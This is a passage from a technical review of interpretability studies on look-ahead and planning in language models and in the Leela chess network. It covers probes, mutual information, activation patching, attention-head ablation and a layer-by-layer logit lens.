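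The token-pair baseline in *Future Lens* is a control of the first type, but a weak one, since it ignores nearly all of the context. Even a strong control can't distinguish between pre-caching, where the network computes information because it helps predict a later token, and breadcrumbs, where the network computes the same information because it helps predict the current one.

### The next paragraph

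In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode whole upcoming paragraphs rather than single tokens. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, generate roughly a million texts, and saved its residual stream at the paragraph breaks. They used two methods to predict the paragraph after each break. The first inserts the saved activations from every layer into a copy of the model whose only input is a paragraph break, and has that copy generate text. The second trains a linear map from the activations to the vector that SONAR, a separate text autoencoder, would assign to the next paragraph. SONAR then decodes the predicted vector into text.

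For comparison, the researchers also gave the blank model the first few tokens of the real paragraph and had it generate the rest. They measured similarity as the cosine between text embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

| Reconstruction | Mean similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank model, no information | 0.20 |
| Activations inserted in a blank model | 0.43 |
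| Blank model plus 5 real tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 |
| Llama rewriting from the full context | 0.82 |

The activations at the break thus carry about as much information as five tokens of the paragraph. They convey the subject better than the details. A language model judged that 76% of the SONAR reconstructions were at least in a related field, compared with 4% for the blank model, but that only 3% shared supporting facts with the original. Of the texts generated from inserted activations, 43% were at least in a related field and 15% shared supporting facts. When the researchers used activations from the end of the prompt to reconstruct an outline of the entire document, 54% of the outlines matched the subject at least moderately, and only 24% shared even minimal detail.

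These comparisons do little to answer the objection from context. Each prompt specified a type of text, a title and a list of topics, so a reader of the prompt could also have named the likely subject of the next paragraph. The blank model had no access to the prompt. Text rewritten from the full context, which included the prompt, was much closer to the original than either decoder's output. Pochinkov and colleagues define a model as planning at a given scale if content at that scale can be decoded before the model writes it. Llama plans paragraphs by that definition, but it remains unclear whether it does so by the stricter definition used here, which requires a chosen goal that shapes the steps before it.

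Their timing experiment is more informative. They used Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, to generate pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture. They then inserted activations from positions around the paragraph break into a copy of the model run without the original text. Over 20 pairs, the output's similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. The model seems to assemble its information about a paragraph when it reaches that paragraph. But this method outputs whatever the model would write next, which before the break is the rest of the first paragraph. A plan for the second paragraph could exist at those positions without appearing in the output.

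### Events in stories

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) test the objection most directly in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They gave four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. A language model then marked 23,355 main events, about twelve per story, and labelled each with one or more kinds of change: inside a character, between characters, or in the story world. Three human annotators checked the marked events in 30 of the stories, and 91.9% of those events were accepted by at least two of the three.

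At the end of each event, the researchers used a linear probe on the hidden state to predict the labels of events that had not started yet. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on embeddings of the same text from a separate embedding model. One embedding covered the whole story so far, and another was the average of embeddings of its parts. Scores are average precision, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when the probe ranks events that have a label above events that lack it.

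| Model | Score for the next event | Gain over label frequencies | Gain over the better text predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

In all four models, the probe beat a guess based on label frequencies for at least the next four events. In Gemma, it did so for the next nine, though very few stories were long enough to test the largest distances. The probes also beat the text predictors for the next event, but from the second event onwards, no probe significantly outperformed both of them.

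Taken alone, Jung and colleagues' first comparison would suggest a horizon of four events or more, but the second suggests that most of this reach comes from the story itself. An unresolved quarrel makes a change between characters likely at some point, and a probe on the text embeddings can detect that as well as a probe on the network can. For the next event, the network does seem to make some information accessible that the embeddings lack. Annotated events are only 344 characters of text apart on average, so this horizon is a few sentences long. A stronger text predictor might also close the gap. Embeddings of only the most recent text did better than the two main embeddings in three of the models, though still worse than the hidden states.

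The researchers also steered OLMo by taking the direction their probe used to predict a coming change between characters and adding it to the model's activations at every step of the story. At one of the higher strengths, adding the direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. Doubling the strength increased these effects to a rise of 26 points and a fall of 33, but some stories became repetitive, and 7 in 100 of the stories written with the direction added had no recognisable events. Adding a random direction of the same size also lowered the share, though by less than subtracting the probe's direction did.

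In Gemma, whose next events were the easiest to decode, the same procedure failed. Steering in either direction reduced the share of these events, and much of the text became incoherent. So a direction that predicts future events well does not necessarily control them. Even in OLMo, where the procedure succeeded, the intervention runs throughout the story, so it may simply make the model write more about relationships at every moment without changing any representation of a particular future event.

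### Measuring shared information

Because a probe may do the work itself, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid training a predictor of the future altogether. They measure how much the network's states before it starts writing have in common with its states later on. The procedure has five steps:

1. They run a trained model on a prefix of T tokens and let it write a continuation. They save all hidden states of the prefix except those of the last layer, and separately the last-layer state at each later position, which determines the token the model outputs there.
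2. These collections are far too large to compare directly, so they train a compressor for each, a vector-quantised variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a collection of states into one short vector and replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned list. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original states from the entry, which forces the list to capture their main differences. The number of the chosen entry is the code.
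3. Across the whole data set, they count how often each prefix code a occurs together with each later code b.
4. From the counts they compute the mutual information,

   I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

   where the sum runs over all pairs of codes.
5. They divide by the largest value in the same experiment.

Take, for example, two prefix codes and two later codes, all equally common. If the first prefix code always occurs with the first later code and the second with the second, the prefix code determines the later code, and I = log 2, or one bit. If all four combinations are equally frequent, I = 0. Because of the last step, only the shape of the curve over distance is meaningful, and its height is not comparable between tasks.

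Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on two tasks. The first was to continue sentences from an artificial grammar. The information that the prefix states shared with later tokens was highest for the first token after the prefix and had dropped to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. The second task was to write a path from a fixed start node to a fixed goal node, given a randomly ordered list of the connections in a graph. On this task the information did not fade. In paths of four nodes, the prefix states shared more information with the second intermediate node, which is next to the goal, than with the first. The researchers suggest that there is less uncertainty about the node next to the goal, and that the model may work backwards. In paths of six nodes, information about all four intermediate nodes stayed comparatively high.

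This method does not use a probe, but it is still open to the objection that the context alone could explain the result. The series 0, 2, 4, 6, for example, would also give high mutual information between early and late states. Path-finding is better evidence because the node names have no fixed meaning and the model has to work out from the list which nodes connect.

The researchers used the same task to test whether the model's states also encode an alternative solution. Every graph contained two correct paths and a decoy path, with no intermediate nodes in common. Using only the problems that the model solved, the researchers measured how much information the prefix states contained about the correct path that the model did *not* write, and divided this by how much they contained about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the states contain more information about the unused solution than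 about the decoy.

| Training objective | Four-node paths: ratio (accuracy) | Six-node paths: ratio (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 (92%) | 1.45 (60%) |
| Predict several tokens at once | 6.29 (88%) | 1.82 (85%) |

The decoy is a good control for context because its connections also appear in the prompt. The prefix states contain information that distinguishes the unused correct path from the decoy. This information could come from search, but there are simpler explanations. On a four-node path, each intermediate node is a direct neighbour of the start or the goal, so a network could pick out these nodes by a local rule without tracing any route. This rule misses the middle nodes of six-node paths, where the ratio is much closer to 1. The ratios also don't show that the network compared the two solutions.

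### Reasoning steps and blocks

Many models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model's hidden states already encoded the conclusion before it wrote these steps, the steps might contribute little to the answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for signs of such early encoding in Qwen3-32B and in a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained to reason on their twelve test tasks. Their probes used single hidden states along the chain to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer.

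One of the tasks is parity, the digit-counting problem described above. The prompt determines the answer from the start, and the models count through the digits in writing. The table shows the probability the probe assigned to the correct answer after each of the last digits, where 0.50 is chance.

| Model | Third-last digit | Second-last digit | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
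| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

The probe did no better than chance right up to the second-last digit. This also bears on the objection from context, because it shows that a future word can be fully determined by the text and still not be decodable from the network. A probe's results depend on which computations the network has done so far.

On questions of general knowledge, by contrast, the probe could often partly predict the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu and colleagues regard this as a vague first impression. On almost all the tasks, the early probe was less accurate than the model was when it had to answer without reasoning. The early probe was still useful for deciding when to skip the reasoning. When the researchers did so wherever the probe's confidence was very high, Qwen3-32B answered 16.2% of one set of common-sense questions directly and none of the parity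 problems, and its average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

Predictions of upcoming tokens worsened with distance. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy stayed high further ahead only in tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. The probe for reasoning length worked well on parity, but the amount of reasoning in that task grows with the number of digits in the prompt, so the result need not reflect a long-range plan. The probe did poorly on a graph problem called Cycle, where the length depends on the route between two points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic horizon" and work mostly from one step to the next.

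Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, reached a somewhat more positive conclusion with Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which one moves coloured blocks one at a time from a starting arrangement to a goal. They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, to fill in the colours in a plan of up to six steps. The models completed 61% and 63% of the hardest plans without error. The researchers trained probes on 400 correct plans to read the colours of future steps. The middle and upper layers contained information about the next few steps, but the probes were less accurate for steps further away.

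A probe could predict some later steps from the context alone. In one example from the paper, white lies on gray, and the goal includes "gray on black". The correct plan is to pick up white, put it on the table, pick up gray and stack it on black. A probe at the first step that predicts "black" for the fourth may only be detecting the goal, which contains that word. Predicting that white has to move first takes slightly more, since the probe must connect the goal with the starting position. Men and colleagues found that when the models fill in a colour, they attend mainly to the goal and the most recent steps. That would be equally consistent with a model that looks up each colour when it is needed and one that already has the plan.

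### How far ahead, and how many branches

In these studies, how far ahead decoders can predict text depends on what they predict. The range is short for exact tokens: linear decoders recovered the fourth token ahead in GPT-J about one time in six, and in ordinary text Ma and Rui's probes were no longer useful by the eighth. Decoders can predict broad categories, such as a paragraph's subject or the type of a coming event, much further ahead, but these are also the easiest to predict from the preceding text. The only study that made a direct text-only comparison on natural writing found that the network's internal states gave an advantage only for the next event.

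The results disagree most on graph problems. In the path-finding models, the states before the first output share information with every later node. In Xu and colleagues' Cycle problem, which asks whether two points are connected, the answer became decodable only once the model had written out a complete path or cycle. Training may explain part of the difference. The path-finding models had to write the path immediately, so they had to do much of the work inside the network to solve the problem. The reasoning models could write out each step and read it back, and without written reasoning they scored close to chance on Cycle. The methods also differ, because Xu and colleagues read one hidden state at a time, while Ustaomeroglu and colleagues summarise every position and nearly every layer of the prefix and would detect information that no single state contains. A weak result from a single-state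 probe therefore does not prove that the network as a whole has no plan.

There is much less evidence about branching. The path-finding ratios are evidence that small models trained on one artificial task retain some information about a solution they do not use. It is unknown whether large language models do this in ordinary writing. A probe trained on the text a model wrote is poorly suited to testing this, because that text contains only one of the possible continuations.

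Apart from the steering of OLMo, the evidence for long-range information in these studies is correlational, unlike the causal tests on rhymes.

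## Interventions on future moves in the chess network Leela

The standard OthelloGPT gains nothing from looking ahead, because its training games consist of random legal moves. Leela, however, was trained to predict the results of a search through possible continuations, and information about later moves can improve such predictions. Chess also has a known best continuation that researchers can look for inside the network, which ordinary writing lacks.

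### The network and its training

Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores mainly promising continuations. The network outputs a policy, which guides the search by giving every legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position the search reaches. The engine then plays the move that the search has visited most often.

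Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how the policy learns from this search. If the search visits move m a total of N(m) times, the training target for that move is its share of all visits,

π(m) = N(m) / Σ_k N(k)

and training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy

−Σ_m π(m) ln p(m)

where p(m) is the probability the network gives to the move. A move that received 700 of 800 visits, for example, has a target of 0.875. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied, known as T82, learned from search records that an earlier network had helped to produce.

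The policy learns to predict, in one forward pass, the result of a search through many continuations. It could do this by looking ahead or by using heuristics, and researchers study it without the search program to find out which.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. Its 64 positions are the squares of the board, and each square has a residual stream of 768 numbers. The input marks every piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, so it already contains the "mine" and "yours" coding that OthelloGPT learned in training. The input for each square also includes a fixed code for the squares that some type of piece could reach from it in one move.

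After the last layer, the network computes two vectors for every square, one for its role as a starting square and one for its role as a landing square. The score for moving a piece from square s to square t is

score(s, t) = a_s · b_t

where a_s is the starting vector of s and b_t the landing vector of t. The network then removes illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. Everything it has worked out about a move must therefore reach one of that move's two squares by the end.

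The original network received earlier positions from the game as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to rely on the current position alone, because altering a whole game history sensibly would have been difficult. They found that it played just as well afterwards. The fine-tuned network therefore can't carry a plan over from one turn to the next and has to work out each move from the current board.

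### Strong play without a search program

A bot that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, far beyond most amateurs. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, went further with a transformer of 270 million parameters. They trained it on 15.3 billion evaluations of individual moves by the chess engine Stockfish, which does search. Their network predicts the value of each legal move, and the program simply plays the move with the highest prediction. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. In a tournament between programs it was about as strong as Leela's policy, which solved 88.6% of the same puzzles. (Ruoss and colleagues describe T82 as a convolutional network, at a time when its developers had not published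 the details, whereas Jenner, Sandmann and their colleagues describe and analyse a transformer.)

Memorisation can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions occurred in the training data. But the result doesn't establish whether the network looks ahead. It could instead have learned to predict the outcome of Stockfish's search from features of the position, much as an experienced player often judges a position without calculating moves ahead. Either explanation could account for good scores on what Ruoss and colleagues measured, which was how well the network plays and how closely it agrees with Stockfish. They also found that in completely won positions the network sometimes chose almost at random among several winning moves, because it valued them all at close to 100%. This weakness comes from how they scored forced wins, so it isn't evidence against look-ahead within a single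 pass. It does show that a program can play at a very high level without sticking to one line of play.

### Choosing puzzles and altering boards

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a principal variation of at least three moves. They wanted positions that simple rules would be unlikely to solve, and they used a much weaker network with only 390,000 parameters to find them. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation. They also required Leela to give at least 50% to each of those moves, and the weak network to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the continuation was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in forty. (Diogo Cruz, who later reused the data, reports somewhat stricter cut-offs of 5% for the weak network's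 first move and 70% for the reply.)

The researchers kept only the puzzles that Leela solves because they were looking for one particular line inside the network. When Leela solves a puzzle, the correct line is the obvious candidate, but when it fails, it could be representing any of many wrong lines. Because of this selection, the results don't measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games, where most positions contain no hidden tactic.

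For activation patching, they also needed a corrupted version of each position. They generated a few hundred candidates per board, each with a single change: an added pawn, a missing pawn, or another piece moved to an empty square. They then kept candidates that met three conditions:

- Leela's probability for the previously best move fell below 10%.
- The weak network's log-odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2.
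- The position did not become much better for the player, since in that case some new and obvious move might simply have replaced the old one.

From these candidates, the researchers chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. This change spoils the winning move for a reason that Leela detects but the weak network does not. The researchers set the cut-offs by looking at example positions and did not adjust them in response to results about Leela's internals, which reduces the risk that they tuned the data until look-ahead appeared.

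In the puzzle described earlier, White gives up a knight to mate with the rook (Ng6, hxg6, Rh4 mate). The corrupted version differs on the square h6. Black's pawn leaves the h-file when it takes the knight, and the rook then attacks along that file, so a change on h6 can decide whether the attack gets through. The change matters for the first move, Ng6, only because it affects the third, Rh4.

### Patching the square of the 3rd move

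If Leela looks ahead in this puzzle, it has to connect h6 with the rook's arrival on h4, and then h4 with the decision to move the knight to g6. Jenner and colleagues tested this by patching the residual stream one square and one layer at a time, copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean one.

Patching h6 had the largest effect on the knight move in the early layers, patching h4 in the middle layers, and patching g6 in the late layers. The early result was inevitable because h6 is the only square on which the two runs differ at the start. The late result is unsurprising because the network computes the score of the knight move partly from the final activations on g6. In the middle layers, h4 is the square where the rook would land two moves later. It is empty on both boards and its activations start out identical, so any difference there must have come from h6 through the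 attention heads. Information from h6 therefore passed through h4 on its way to the decision about g6.

The same sequence appeared on average across the whole data set. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the 3rd move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers found the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the corrupted one and the landing squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. These largest effects averaged only 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%. This comparison is demanding because it uses the maximum over about sixty squares per puzzle, many of which hold pieces involved in the tactics.

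In puzzles where the opponent's reply (the 2nd move) lands on a different square from the other moves, intervening on that square has no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The reply may have little effect because it is usually obvious in these puzzles, or because losing information about the best reply doesn't lower the network's evaluation of the first move. The second explanation works when any other reply would be even worse for the opponent. It is less convincing in a puzzle like the example, where the rook's file opens only because Black captures. If Leela worked through the moves strictly in order, one would expect intervening on the reply's square to have a clearer effect.

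### Attention heads that use the future move

To find how the information on h4 reaches g6, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other head.

The board has 64 squares, so each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of sending and receiving squares. In L12H12, the weight that carries information from the 3rd move's landing square to the 1st move's (h4 to g6 in the example) was often large, and it was the head's largest weight in 29.8% of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time".

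They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. A single pass through Leela involves about 1.5 million attention weights, yet removing one of them can change the chosen move. The head's location also fits the patching results, in which the landing square of the 3rd move matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the landing square of the 1st move becomes more important after layer 12.

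However, the effect stayed below 1.5 in most puzzles. Other heads may carry the same information in those puzzles, or Leela may find the move in some other way. The ablation can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Look-ahead should also involve working out what a future move would achieve. Some of Leela's attention heads follow the way a particular piece moves. A "knight head", for instance, connects squares a knight's move apart. By inspecting attention patterns, the researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread over all the layers. They suspected that Leela uses these heads to compute the effects a piece would have from a square it hasn't reached yet.

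To test this, they blocked information leaving the landing square of the 3rd move, but only in the heads for the type of piece that makes that move. In the example, they would cut everything that leaves h4 in the rook heads, apart from the connection to d4, where the rook now stands. The network could then still consider the move itself but would have trouble detecting what a rook on h4 attacks. (The example only illustrates the design. It ends with the 3rd move, and for this experiment the researchers used puzzles that continue beyond it.)

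In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the best first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The first comparison is more informative because it shows that the effect depends on which piece will move to the square. If the square mattered only because a lot was happening there, blocking it in bishop heads should lower the log-odds even when the future move is a rook move. Jenner and colleagues note that these heads probably also serve many simpler purposes, such as finding which pieces are under attack now.

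### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

Patching shows that the landing square of the 3rd move matters, but it doesn't show whether the network's activations identify that move. For this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. A head decides how strongly two squares connect by comparing a vector from each, and the probe does the same:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y [ (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c ]

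Here t₁ and t₃ are the landing squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, h_y is the activation vector on square y after a given layer, and U, V and c are learned from examples. The matrices U and V each compress 768 numbers to 32, the size that Leela's own heads use. A second probe of the same form, with its own learned numbers, starts from the predicted landing square and picks out the square the piece comes from:

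Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax_y [ (U′ h_y) · (V′ h_t₃) + c′ ]

In the example, the first probe is given g6, the landing square of Leela's chosen knight move. It compares the activations on g6 with those on each of the 64 squares, and is correct if h4 scores highest. The second probe would have to identify d4 when given h4.

The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the landing square generally rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for the random-weight control. The rise suggests that Leela's layers make the move easier to decode. But the filtering made such high accuracy possible, because it kept only puzzles that Leela solves and in which the reply is nearly forced, so the present position almost determines the 3rd move. It would have been informative to train a probe of similar power on the weaker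 network's activations, because that network receives the same boards but doesn't find the tactic.

Patching, ablation and probing have different weaknesses, but in these puzzles their results agree. The probe can identify the rook's future square, patching shows that the first move depends on information stored there, and the ablations show part of the route by which that information arrives and leaves. Together, these results are good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. The conference version of the paper reports that the results also hold for the network's value output, probably because the policy and the value share the same layers.

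Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments on 23,601 solved puzzles, selected with the same filtering criteria, and their probe reached 90%. They also found signs of look-ahead in puzzles where the correct move appears in the middle layers but not in the final output. Because they used the same network and built on the same code, their work confirms the measurements but doesn't show that other chess networks behave this way.

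### The role of sacrifices

In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the first and second moves land on the same square, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. Usually this means that the player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it, as in the example. Sacrifices look bad at first, so a weak network tends to miss them, and a filter that selects puzzles the network fails will favor them.

Jenner and colleagues reran their experiments separately on puzzles where the two squares coincide and puzzles where they differ. The effects were generally much weaker in the second group. Most still followed the same pattern, but those for the attention head L12H12 did not. In these puzzles, removing the link from the 3rd move to the 1st did less harm than removing all the head's other weights. They also checked whether the head sends its information to the square of the 2nd move instead, but that link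 mattered even less.

The clearest mechanism that Jenner and colleagues found applies mainly to one kind of tactic, and they suggest that the parts they identified may specialise in sacrifices. In other positions, Leela may look ahead less, or may do so by means that these experiments do not isolate.

### Longer lines and different kinds of puzzle

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz starts from this dependence on puzzle type. He labels each puzzle by the squares on which its moves land. The first landing square is 1, and each new square gets the next number. In Ng6, hxg6, Rh4, the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4, so the puzzle belongs to the set 112. If all three moves landed on different squares, it would belong to 123. The prefix M means that the line ends in checkmate, and N means that it doesn't. The example ends in checkmate,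 so its full label is M112.

Cruz used the same 22,000 or so puzzles to study the 3rd and 5th moves, and collected another 2,200 with a line of seven moves. He looked only at sets with at least 50 puzzles. The effect of patching a future landing square depended strongly on the two moves before it:

| Last three landing squares | What happens on the board | Examples | Effect of patching the last square |
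|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 112, 11223 | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 123, 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | 122, 11233 | Weak |

This order held for the 3rd and 5th moves, but only partly for the 7th. The table also shows more precisely why the original data set gave such clear results, since most of that set's puzzles begin with the pattern in the first row.

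The effects of attention heads also varied across the sets. Patching L12H12 reduced the log-odds by an average of 0.73 in set 112 and by less in the others. In set 111, where all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more, although later ablations did not clarify their role. No single head had a strong effect in sets 122 and 123. L12H12 was also more important when the line ended in checkmate. L12H17, which also carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square in some longer puzzles, mattered more when there was no mate. The example puzzle, a sacrifice that leads to mate, is therefore close to an ideal case for the mechanism Jenner and colleagues described.

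In some longer puzzles, L12H12 also connected the square of the 5th move directly to that of the 1st. In the set 11223, it connected the 5th to the 3rd as well. Cruz argues that the head responds to patterns of squares regardless of how far in the future they occur, so a sacrifice on the 3rd move can activate it much as one on the 1st does. If so, Leela has learned something more general than a separate rule for each distance. But the hypothesis doesn't fully fit the set 12334. The last three moves in that set form an AAC pattern, so the hypothesis predicts that the head will mainly carry information from the square of the 5th move. Instead, the head mostly connects the 3rd move to the 1st.

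The paper has weaker evidence for its claim that Leela considers moves up to the 7th. Patching the square of the 7th move had a small effect, which varied considerably between sets of puzzles, and the probe for that square was only slightly more accurate on Leela than on a random network. The evidence for the 5th move (the player's third turn, since players alternate) is much stronger, at least in certain kinds of puzzle.

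Patching the square of an opponent's reply has little effect, but Cruz's probes show that Leela's activations contain information about the replies. In the set 12345, where every move lands on a new square, the probes could identify both the player's and the opponent's landing squares, usually best after layer 13. The 4th move was harder to identify than the later 5th move. Leela might use the information about replies in a form spread over several squares, or the probes might recover the replies from the other moves without Leela using that information.

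### Two lines of play at once

These results all concern a single line of play, but search compares several. Based on a separate set of 609 puzzles, Cruz reports that Leela considers multiple lines.

Cruz selected positions in which Leela gives each of two first moves, A and B, at least 30% probability. After either move, the network had to give at least 70% to one reply and then at least 70% to one follow-up. One of the two lines had to be the principal variation. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares so that patching could distinguish them. Cruz left out checkmates because Leela seems to process them differently. He also chose corrupted boards that satisfied the filtering conditions for both lines. These conditions reduced more than 4 million Lichess puzzles to 609.

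Two of the patching results are relevant to search. Patching the landing square of either first move, A or B, made the other more likely. Patching the landing square of the third move in either line often made the other line's first move more likely too. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network evaluates alternatives and their longer-term consequences.

The second result does support the view that both lines are present. A square that becomes important only two moves into line B affects the choice that Leela makes now, and the same is true of line A. But the rise in A's probability is weaker evidence of comparison than it may appear, because a network's probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose A and B share almost all the probability, and let z_A and z_B be the scores that the network computes for them before it converts scores into probabilities. Then

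log-odds(A) = ln(p_A / p_B) = z_A − z_B

If patching damages line B and lowers z_B by 1, the log-odds of A rise by 1. If both lines started at 50%, A rises to 73%, even if the network processes A just as it did before. Two separate calculations, one for each line, would therefore produce the pattern that Cruz found.

The subtraction is a comparison in a minimal sense, since the network scores two futures and the higher score tends to win. But every policy network ends with this step, including one that scores its moves by rules of thumb, so it can't distinguish search. Cruz also found that when both lines contain the sacrifice pattern, L12H12 handles them independently, carrying information from each line's third move to its own first move and hardly any between the lines. In a few hand-made positions with two different mates, the head did connect squares from different lines. Cruz sees this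 as a possible sign of a more sophisticated evaluation, but the head might equally be matching squares imprecisely when several look alike.

The test therefore shows that Leela represents two lines, each of which affects its own first move, but it does not show search. Reporting the raw scores would have helped, because a change in z_A when line B was damaged and line A was intact would be evidence that the network relates one line to the other. Giving the opponent a real choice would be even more useful, since chess search depends on finding the opponent's strongest reply. Both studies chose puzzles with nearly forced replies, so neither tests whether Leela compares the opponent's options.

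Cruz's results should also be read with some caution. He plots them for groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, and the effects are smaller than in puzzles with one clear solution. He attributes this partly to Leela's preference between the two moves, which he estimates was noticeably uneven in half to two thirds of the puzzles.

### Multi-move patterns or a general procedure

Nearly all of these results are compatible with the view that Leela relies on heuristics. Over many training games, a network might learn that a knight sacrifice next to the king works when a rook can reach the file that the capture opens. A part of the network that detects this multi-move pattern might well store information at the rook's future square, and disturbing the activations there would then make the network less likely to choose the sacrifice. This would still be look-ahead by the definition used here, but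 it would depend on familiar patterns rather than a general procedure for working out the consequences of moves in any position.

Neither study settles which description is better. Jenner and colleagues say they have no precise account of the algorithm. They found some of the places where Leela represents information about a future move and some of the routes by which it travels, but not how Leela picks out h4 in the first place. One obstacle is an unusual component of Leela that adjusts the attention weights using information from the whole board, which makes it hard to explain why a head attends to one square rather than another. Cruz likewise says his results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

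Unfamiliar positions should distinguish a general procedure from learned patterns, since the procedure would still work there and the patterns would tend to fail. Cruz proposes tests on positions unlike those in the training data and on chess with slightly changed rules. His hand-made puzzles are a small step in this direction. He wanted positions of type 112 in which two different first moves both lead to mate on the player's next turn, found none among the 4 million Lichess puzzles, and built his own. Even in fairly simple cases, Leela did not always choose either mate. In one of them it preferred a rook move, and the attention head L12H12 attended only weakly to the squares of the two mating lines. After Cruz changed the position to make the rook moves less attractive, Leela preferred the mates, and the head attended to their squares much more strongly. A reliable procedure for looking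 two moves ahead should have found the mates in the first position too. However, Leela's training doesn't particularly reward the fastest win, so if the rook move also won, training would have done little to make the network prefer the mate.

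## Reading Leela layer by layer and feature by feature

The patching experiments changed information inside Leela and measured the effect on its final move, but they show less about how the choice of move develops over the network's 15 layers. Sandmann and colleagues read a full set of move probabilities from every layer and found many puzzles in which a middle layer gives the winning move the highest probability but the output does not.

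### A move distribution from every layer

Their method extends the logit lens, a technique from research on language models. It takes the residual stream after some layer and passes it directly to the output stage, skipping the layers in between. In most current language models this is simple because later layers only add to the stream. Leela also rescales the stream after each addition:

h′ = Norm(α h + Attention(h))

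h_next = Norm(α h′ + MLP(h′))

Here Norm is the rescaling step and α is a constant of about 2.34. To read layer k, Sandmann and colleagues set the attention and MLP outputs of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling. The policy output then turns the activations on the 64 squares into move probabilities as usual. The method adds no trained parts. Some other versions of the lens train a decoder to reproduce the network's final output, which would tend to hide any disagreement between that output and the middle layers.

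Leela's policy output learned to work with the last layer's activations, so readings from earlier layers could have been meaningless. As a check, the researchers played the layers against each other in a tournament, in which each pair met from 200 openings with both colours. These are the ratings when each layer always plays its most probable move:

| Reading taken after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
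| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

Playing strength grows quickly up to layer 5, slowly up to layer 11, and then by more than 1,100 points over the last three layers. The ranking of moves has little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12. Leela therefore does not gradually refine a good early ranking, as one might expect of a network that adds up many shallow computations. The timing fits look-ahead, since information about the 3rd move reaches the square of the 1st move around layer 12. But the late jump in strength could also occur if the last layers combined rules of thumb from earlier ones.

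One of their examples resembles the rook puzzle from the earlier experiments. Black gives up a knight on g3, White's pawn takes it, and Black's rook mates on h6. Queen moves rank highest before the first layer, captures in the early layers, and a losing queen check in layers 9 and 10. At layer 12 the top move is rook to h6, at 51.7%. The knight sacrifice rises to 49.2% at layer 13 and 87.5% in the output.

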